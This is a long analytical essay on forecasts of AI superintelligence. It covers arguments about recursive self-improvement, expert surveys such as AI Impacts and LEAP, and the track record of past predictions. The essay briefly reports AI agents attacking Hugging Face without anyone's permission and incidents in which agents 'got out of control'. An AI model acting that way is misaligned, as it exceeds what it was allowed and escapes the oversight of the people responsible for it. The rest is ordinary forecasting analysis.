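LeCun also calls language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He left Meta to build "world models", which learn to predict what will happen next in their surroundings. He thinks robots will need something like this to do tasks they weren't trained for. He may be right, but he has a company to promote, as Altman and Amodei do.

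François Chollet has long doubted that language models can reason about unfamiliar problems. But in 2025 he changed his estimate for AGI from about ten years away to about five, because newer models had begun to adapt to new problems as they worked on them.

The best reply to this argument is that AI may be able to help invent the missing ability without having it. A model that never learns from its mistakes could still run thousands of experiments on learning, as long as people or software record the results.

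Missing abilities have also been a poor guide to what AI can do. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not", in a post that Willison (2025) shared. Litt suspected that weakness at long-term planning and consistency, along with a lack of training data, stood in the way, but he allowed that some of these obstacles might soon disappear. Sixteen months later a mathematician at Anthropic proved the hypothesis with Claude.

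Marcus wrote in his predictions for 2026 that many would agree scaling had reached "a point of diminishing returns". AI's progress didn't slow down that year, though scaling alone may still have had diminishing returns. He also said that hybrids of neural networks and classical software were on the rise. Mathematicians' use of Lean, a conventional program, to check many AI proofs gives that claim some support, although checking a proof is a smaller job than finding one.

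In Seoul, LeCun said that AI only replays what humanity already knows, except in mathematics and software. That is a large exception, because AI research is mostly software and mathematics.

### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Models improve fastest on tasks that a computer can score. A new theory or a business plan, by contrast, may take years to judge.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They complain that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use checkable tasks. Their own project, CRUX, gives agents long, messy tasks instead. In its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers written by agents built on the best models.

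This is good evidence that those agents could not yet do open-ended research. It is weaker evidence that the gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks is growing, because showing a trend takes at least two measurements. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. The gap could also widen while AI improves quickly at both kinds of task. If AI's score on checkable tasks rose from 20 to 90 while its score on open-ended tasks rose from 10 to 40, the gap would grow from 10 points to 50, even though the open-ended score had quadrupled.

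Patel gave the example of Copernicus when he introduced an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao in March 2026. Copernicus's Sun-centred model of the planets was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. A training process that rewarded accuracy would have rejected Copernicus's model, but some astronomers kept working on it. Nobody understands their judgment well enough to turn it into a scoring rule.

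By November Patel thought this mattered much less for AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million reward each, without being able to do either. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can find out by trying the change.

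Cindy Wu objected on X that the hard part is defining a score that models can't cheat. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good scores already exist. A company can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. It could also test whether a model trained on no text written after 1700 can work out general relativity, a much harder version of Hassabis's Einstein Test. The text-prediction score is essentially OpenAI's perplexity measure and has the same weaknesses. The video-game score is more convincing because it measures the ability that models lack.

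Wu also doubted that AI could supply the data. Patel had worked with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, on a study of why pre-training improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially, which takes no expertise in law or medicine. If AI can do that work, one bottleneck disappears. But the study used publicly released datasets and looked only at pre-training, so it doesn't show that AI can write good practice tasks for fields where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

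AI might therefore be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others for quite a long time. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes several years around 2030 in which AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most office jobs. *My AI Opinions* makes a similar point about superintelligence. It argues that an AI might beat experts in some contest because it is far better at certain parts, while still being very bad at others, and that true genius takes many skills.

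### What limits the speed of self-improvement?

Faster thinking speeds up only the part of research that consists of thinking. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose researchers spend 80% of their time planning and writing code, and the other 20% waiting for experiments. If AI does the planning and coding ten times as fast, research becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast, unless it also found ways to learn more from fewer experiments.

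The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs (Lambert, 2026, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*). He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make models "dramatically different in nature". He suggests that staff at AI companies expect AI to overtake them because they see the most acceleration in engineering. In March, he had similarly argued that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast takeoff (Lambert, 2026, *Lossy self-improvement*).

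Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic, then had second thoughts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the report concerns the automation of AI research and contains no evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to AI that beats experts at everything (TED-AI). That step might depend on data from outside AI research, which a company can't collect just by thinking harder. Most people with long timelines doubt this step, so the report should not change their minds about it.

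He also thinks extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI contributed less to it, and the pace depends more on how quickly Anthropic can add chips. Outsiders can't easily settle this. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

Energy is another limit. In an earlier interview with Bankless, titled *Dwarkesh Patel*, Patel said that companies could not keep making their training runs four times as large every year, because they would run out of energy by 2028, or 2030 at the latest. Five years of that growth would make the runs 1,024 times as large.

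People who expect a fast loop can reply that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and that automated researchers would find those algorithms sooner. Their argument also doesn't require an enormous speed-up, since 3.6 times the normal pace, as in the example above, would fit more than three and a half years of progress into one. The energy limit may also come too late to support the doubters' case much. If growth continues until 2029, companies will get most of their extra computing power in the years for which Amodei and Hassabis predict expert-level AI. The limit is a better reason to expect slow progress in the 2030s if those predictions turn out to be wrong.

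### Do effects lag behind capability?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI's effects would be slow. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and objected to treating it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

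Their 2026 essay with Bommasani announced a non-profit research group, STABL, and placed it on a chart of how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Kapoor and colleagues describe many heads of AI companies as technological determinists, who take AI's power seriously and ignore the obstacles. They put some of the industry's harshest critics in the same corner, because those critics rely mainly on slowing AI down to keep society safe. In the opposite corner are people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously, and think too few others do.

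Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon. A defender of the status quo answers that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, rather than finding drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the defender, but ask whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

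This view has some historical support. In their 2025 interview, Erdil and Besiroglu argued that the Industrial Revolution depended on much more than horsepower. Farming, transport, law and finance all changed at around the same time, and people moved to cities. Karpathy likewise expects AI to spread slowly and continue an existing trend of economic growth. A reader of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* replied that growth has been accelerating under this trend. The reader argued that earlier technologies sped up growth when they increased the number of minds having ideas, and that with AI this number no longer depends on how many children people have.

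The argument about slow effects is persuasive for hospitals and courts. It works less well for AI companies, which can start using a new model on the day they finish training it. AI can also have effects without anyone adopting it, as when agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone's permission. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by calling for a more resilient society and describing resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. But their argument about institutions doesn't rule out a superintelligence in a laboratory in 2028.

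### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

Patel had spent about a year and a half arguing that models lacked basic learning abilities, so his prediction of superintelligence by 2030 was a surprise.

| When | Patel's view |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | AGI is not right around the corner, because models lack continual learning |
| December 2025 | "Moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term" |
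| Early 2026 | Superintelligence is probably at least the better part of a decade away |
| November 2026 | AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027 |

The third row is his recollection in November of what he would have said. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. His definition is closer to TED-AI than to Bostrom's, although he expects such AI to surpass people at everything soon afterwards.

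The biggest reason Patel changed his mind was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks the strengths that helped them in mathematics, great persistence and a knack for connecting ideas from different fields, are also useful in AI research. Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of how much their researchers were using AI also influenced him.

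The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years before they did, since many already knew about attention, its central mechanism. A tireless AI might have combined the ideas sooner. But it is much easier to see which ideas to combine after somebody has done it, and in 2015 researchers had plenty of other ideas that led nowhere.

Patel then argues that a better learning method tends to help with all kinds of tasks. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. So AI that is good only at AI research could produce AI that is good at most things. He imagines such AI making as much progress in one year as there was in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

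He still says current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he has changed his mind about how long these weaknesses will last. In 2025 he thought the lack of continual learning would hold AI back for years, and now he expects automated researchers to fix it.

The whole forecast depends on that step. Success in mathematics is only indirect evidence for it, because nobody knows what a solution to continual learning would look like. A solution discovered mainly by AI would be much stronger evidence.

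Patel's change of mind also adds less to the other recent ones because it was not fully independent of them. He thanks Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project for helping him research and write the essay, and he published his interview with Christiano the same week. All of them were reacting to much the same evidence, especially METR's report. Mowshowitz thinks many people should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies first described how fast they were moving. He also worries that some are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

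## What do surveys of experts show, and what does the majority think?

Most AI researchers and forecasters who have answered surveys think AI will match people at nearly all work around the middle of this century. But hardly any of them have been asked when superintelligence will arrive, and the newest large survey of AI researchers with published forecast dates is from October 2023. So probably only a minority of AI researchers expect superintelligence soon, but the evidence for this is indirect and old.

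### The 2012–13 survey by Müller and Bostrom

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom were among the first to ask AI researchers about superintelligence. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups, and 170 of about 549 people replied. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, went online again in 2025, so its answers can look newer than they are.

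They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming no major disruption to science. To count as HLMI, a machine only had to match a typical person in most professions. They then asked respondents to suppose that HLMI existed and to estimate the chance that, within 2 years and within 30 years, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". That is slightly weaker than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains.

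| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI by | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
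| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The dates and percentages in the last three columns are medians. People usually quote the bottom row, but participants in the AGI conferences strongly influenced it because they supplied 42% of the replies. The overall median of 75% is higher than that of every group except theirs. People who go to a conference on AGI are more likely than most to think it is achievable, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted these conferences.

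Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, thought only the most-cited authors were a reasonable sample. The respondents in most other surveys up to then were AGI enthusiasts, were mostly not AI scientists, or were included for a reason as arbitrary as attending a particular event. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* similarly complained that the organisers of a later poll had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, given them memos by its leading figures to read, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed.

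The most-cited authors gave even odds of HLMI by 2050 and even odds of superintelligence within 30 years after that. They thought a quick jump from one to the other was unlikely. Only 29 of them replied, so a few different answers could have changed the result substantially.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, has run a much larger series of surveys. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences in the previous year. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) took part between October 5 and 24.

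This time HLMI had to cover every task. On average, the 1,714 people who answered this question gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents. It then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

#### What "50% by 2047" means

2047 is the year by which the averaged forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI, not the year by which half of the researchers expect it. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves.

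An average like this can hide how much people disagree. If half of the researchers were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2030, and the other half were certain that it would not arrive before 2100, the average would stay at 50% from 2030 to 2100, although nobody had given that answer. Similarly, the 10% average for 2027 could mean that every researcher gave it a 10% chance, or that one in ten was certain and the rest ruled it out. The real answers were spread widely between such extremes.

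The curve also depends on how analysts draw it. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls. Different reasonable choices would give somewhat different dates from the same answers.

#### What the researchers thought about superintelligence

Only about 280 of the respondents estimated the chance that AI vastly better than humans would follow HLMI. Their median estimates were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. These had hardly changed since 2016, when the thirty-year estimate was 50%. Another 299 people judged the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Their median answer was that the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong.

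Respondents weren't asked when superintelligence would arrive, but the two forecasts allow a rough estimate. Multiplying a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 by a 10% chance of vastly better AI within two years of HLMI gives about a 1% chance that superintelligence follows HLMI by 2029. This is probably too low, because people who expect HLMI early may also expect faster progress afterwards. Superintelligence could also come before HLMI, since HLMI requires cheap robots as well as clever software. But even several times 1% would be far below the one-in-three chance Christiano gave for a single year.

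#### Who didn't answer

About 85% of the researchers contacted did not take part. That is normal for so large a survey, but it matters if their views differed from those of the people who answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objects to how the questions about human extinction were framed, reports that Thomas Dietterich, a well-known AI researcher, declined to take part. Researchers who find the subject far-fetched may have been more likely to ignore the invitation, which would make the average predicted date too early.

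Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that the sample was skewed by traits such as location or seniority, but it can't show whether those who didn't respond shared the respondents' opinions.

Surveys may also be biased in the other direction, towards slower progress. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 524 of the 2,652 authors contacted from two leading conferences took part. Those who replied were more likely to work in universities than those who didn't, and their work was cited less. University researchers may expect slower progress than company staff. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical of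 explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. A survey that reaches few company researchers may therefore miss the people who expect the fastest progress, who may know more about it or simply be more enthusiastic.

### How the wording changes the date

Grace and colleagues asked a different group of 774 respondents about all occupations instead of all tasks, and the average forecast reached 50% in 2116, almost seventy years later than for tasks. This is odd, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey, at 75 years, and in the 2022 survey, at 104 years.

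Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Before giving the date for all occupations, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, and most often chose one in computing or mathematics. Anyone who has just pictured the hardest case is likely to give a later date. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may imagine employers replacing their staff, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that no major disruption would hold science back.

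A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave a year for each probability, while the other half gave a probability for each of several periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The second group's forecasts were much later.

| Form of the question in 2023 | Years until a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, naming a year for each probability | 17 | 2040 |
| All tasks, giving a probability for each period | 34 | 2057 |
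| All tasks, both versions combined | 24 | 2047 |
| All occupations, both versions combined | 93 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues also made an indirect estimate. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then assumed that pace would continue. The median projection was 19 years, or about 2042. This is close to the direct answers about tasks, so it gives some reason to prefer 2047 to 2116.

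The date for tasks is also better to compare with the predictions of AI company heads, who mostly predict what AI will be able to do. But the gap between the two dates shows that many researchers had no firm date in mind. Someone could quote 2116 to make experts sound relaxed, or 2040 to make them sound alarmed.

Estimates for unfamiliar events are often this unstable. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller.

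### Surveys that don't give a date

Some of the most quoted surveys are about other questions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research in March 2025. In its survey, which had 475 respondents, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This supports Sutskever's and LeCun's view that something is missing. But it isn't a forecast, because a researcher could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea by 2030. The meaning of "current approach" is also unclear, because companies have changed their methods a good deal since early 2025. A respondent might see the newer models either as more scaling or as supplying part of what was missing.

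Researchers at University College London ran an even bigger survey in the summer of 2024, with 4,260 AI researchers from around the world. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. About 51% said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, but they did not have to say when. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure attitudes, and they criticise surveys that ask researchers for predictions. The wording effects above support their criticism, since expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting when advances will come. But governments and companies have to plan around some date, and without surveys they would probably rely even more on the most outspoken people.

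*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The comparison is loose because the questions and respondents differed, but it suggests that researchers have become more worried. Like the letter that AI company employees signed in July, the newer survey doesn't show when respondents expect superintelligence.

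### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in the summer of 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The institute chose people whom policymakers and business leaders would be likely to consult. It also questions members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

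#### The misread question

Many people got the panel's best-known result wrong. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

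The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. Gizmodo compared the rapid scenario to superintelligence and reported that the average expert disagreed with Silicon Valley.

But the panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened. They had not given the probability of each scenario. A reader pointed out the mistake in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute later corrected its description.

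The two numbers can be very different. Suppose a panellist is sure that progress will be moderate but that 23% of the panel will call it rapid because those members are easily impressed. The panellist will answer 23%, despite seeing no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Another panellist might see a 46% chance that just over half of the panel will choose "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody will. Their answer would also be about 23%, because 0.46 × 50% = 23%. So a forecast of 23% fits any probability from zero to about 46% that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The misreading could have made the experts seem either more or less sceptical than they were.

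Gizmodo's comparison with superintelligence was also loose, because an AI could do everything in the rapid scenario without being far better than the best humans at practically every cognitive task. AI might not even need to do everything in the scenario, since panellists would only have to choose the one that fitted *best*.

The panellists' comments suggest that some were thinking about how fast society changes as well as what AI can do. One wrote that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years". A person could believe that and still expect a superintelligence in a laboratory by 2030.

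#### What the panel thought in spring 2026

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel gave its first forecast for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work.

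Most experts expected AGI before 2100, and the median date was 2050. This was again a prediction about the panel, because respondents estimated the chance that more than half of the panellists would one day agree that AGI existed, and the year they would agree if they ever did. People might take a while to agree, and a company might keep its best system private, so the predicted date could be years later than when somebody builds AGI. But the date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which makes it a little earlier than an unconditional forecast would be.

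Even allowing for all this, 2050 is much later than the dates Amodei and Hassabis have given. Differences in definition could account for a few years of the gap, but hardly twenty.

The panel's forecasts of AI's impact are more mixed. The institute used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8 (a "technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. They therefore saw about a one in three chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by then. It is hard to imagine level 10 without something like superintelligence, so the 11% may be the panel's closest thing to a forecast of superintelligence, though it would leave out any superintelligence that had not had time to change the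 world by 2040.

Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. So experts had become more impressed by AI, but most had not changed their minds much. They all answered before the autumn of 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

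The institute's superforecasters gave lower forecasts than its experts at first, and later revised them more. They were also the more doubtful group in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up so much in the next few years that two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% if they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects better than human researchers.

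### How quickly the answers go out of date

The definitions in these surveys differ, but the median forecasts have always been a few decades away.

| Year of the survey | Respondents | Event | Median date or 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | All four of Müller and Bostrom's groups | HLMI, most professions | 2040 | About 27 |
| 2016 | AI researchers | HLMI, every task | 2061 | 45 |
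| 2022 | AI researchers | HLMI, every task | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | HLMI, every task | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI, as defined by the panel | 2050 | 24 |

Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Muehlhauser suggested that this is because people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, since anything sooner needs a clear path and anything later sounds overconfident. Every date in the table falls within that range. If many respondents were guessing in this way, we can learn little from their forecasts except that they didn't expect AGI in the next few years.

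But the 13-year jump in the forecasts between 2022 and 2023 shows that researchers do react to events. The 2023 forecasts predate models that reason at length, and AI has since solved some of the problems that respondents thought would take decades. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, only 40% of respondents chose artificial neural networks, the basis of all today's leading models, so those forecasts came largely from people who had a different technology in mind.

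Even a recent survey can be out of date within weeks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert predicted that AI would solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. The survey closed on December 20, 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon afterwards. This meant solving only five of the test's 15 problems, but the median expert had expected it to take five years.

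Survey results are published much more slowly than this. The 2023 survey appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025, so people now date the same answers to 2023, 2024 or 2025. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 respondents. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that they should be out soon. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April 2026, still gives 2047 as the result of the most recent large expert survey.

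Grace and colleagues note that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. AI researchers might not have changed their forecasts as much, since LEAP's experts still gave 2050 in the spring of 2026. But it would be surprising if a survey of AI researchers today gave 2047 again.

### Is it only a minority that expects superintelligence soon?

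In 2023, most AI researchers who published in leading journals and conferences almost certainly did not expect superintelligence by 2030. They gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) only a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and most thought that AI vastly better than humans would come more than two years after HLMI. Most of LEAP's experts probably did not expect superintelligence by 2030 either when surveyed in spring 2026, because few people who expect AGI around 2050 also expect superintelligence by 2030. It is not known how many AI researchers have changed their minds since the summer of 2026.

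In one survey of experts, though, the majority does expect superintelligence soon. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. Lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that most of them expect AGI-like systems "within a few very short years", with superintelligence following closely behind.

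These respondents know about weapons, intelligence and government, but few of them build AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) explains that the survey aimed to find out what practitioners believe, because their beliefs affect how governments use AI. The result is weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, since many respondents presumably got their dates from the heads of AI companies or from news about them. But it does show that anyone who cites "most experts" has to say which experts. Many respondents said they had revised their predictions in the previous few months, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, and the survey closed before the recent incidents in which AI agents got out of control.

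Calling the early forecasters a minority can also make the majority sound more confident than it is. A researcher who gives HLMI a 10% chance within four years doesn't expect it by then but hasn't ruled it out, and a 10% chance is high enough to matter when the stakes are high. The 2023 respondents disagreed with Amodei and Musk about whether HLMI was likely that soon, but much less about whether it was possible.

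## How accurate have earlier predictions been?

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Some founders of the field predicted human-level machines decades too early. Most people whose forecasts since 2022 can be scored underestimated how fast AI would improve at tests, above all in mathematics. Company leaders have more often predicted advances too early. But nearly all the recent forecasts that can be scored covered only the next few years, and accuracy over that period doesn't show who will be right about superintelligence.

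### Simon, Good and the early optimists

Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Taken at face value, the prediction failed, since no machine in 1980 could do a receptionist's job. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts and read them in context, thinks Simon may have meant something less sweeping. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the economic advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. He had also predicted in 1957, less ambiguously, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

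I. J. Good, who came up with the intelligence explosion, predicted something much closer to superintelligence.

| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, so 1972–1989 |
| 1962 | Machines that redesign themselves and transform science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | More likely than not before 2001 |
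| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his predicted date 16 years later, so the expected wait grew by eight years. He was wrong about the date by his own definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which was one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. His argument that such a machine could design a better one may still be right, because it doesn't depend on the date.

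The early optimism came partly from a belief that a machine that mastered chess would have mastered the essentials of human intelligence. Deep Blue showed that this was wrong, because it could play chess but do nothing else. Alexandr Wang's argument from the Riemann hypothesis is similar, though the models that prove theorems today can also do many other things.

The most extravagant quotation from the period is probably unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was careless elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The famous optimists were not typical even then. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser also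 found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, so the claim that AI researchers have been promising human-level machines for 70 years really describes only the first 17 or so. He found that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about specialised business software.

### The 2012 study and its spreadsheet

In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions and concluded that those of experts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This seemed to show that experts have no special insight into when AI will arrive.

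AI Impacts later found that this came from Armstrong and Sotala misreading a column in their own spreadsheet. No column recorded whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used the column that recorded how the person had reached the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". They counted the 62 predictions with that entry as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. This put the AI researcher Marcus Hutter among the non-experts and Bostrom, a philosopher, among the experts. Five people, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Both Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

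Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. The share who expected AI in 10 to 25 years was 54% among researchers working on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. These differences don't show that experts are more accurate, because Armstrong compared the groups' predictions with each other rather than with what happened.

### Researchers' dates for smaller milestones

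Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers asked about narrower achievements as well as HLMI, and some of those predictions can now be checked. In 2016, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or beating the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*. The blogger Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and was amazed to find that the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, usually by only a few years.

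The 2022 survey asked the same questions, but its predictions were far less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers expected and none arrived later. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers predicted that milestone for 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

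Alexander, like Muehlhauser, suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whenever they are asked. Someone who predicts "about seven years" for every medium-hard task will look brilliant if asked seven years before the breakthrough and foolish if asked three months before it. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later, half the six years that had passed.

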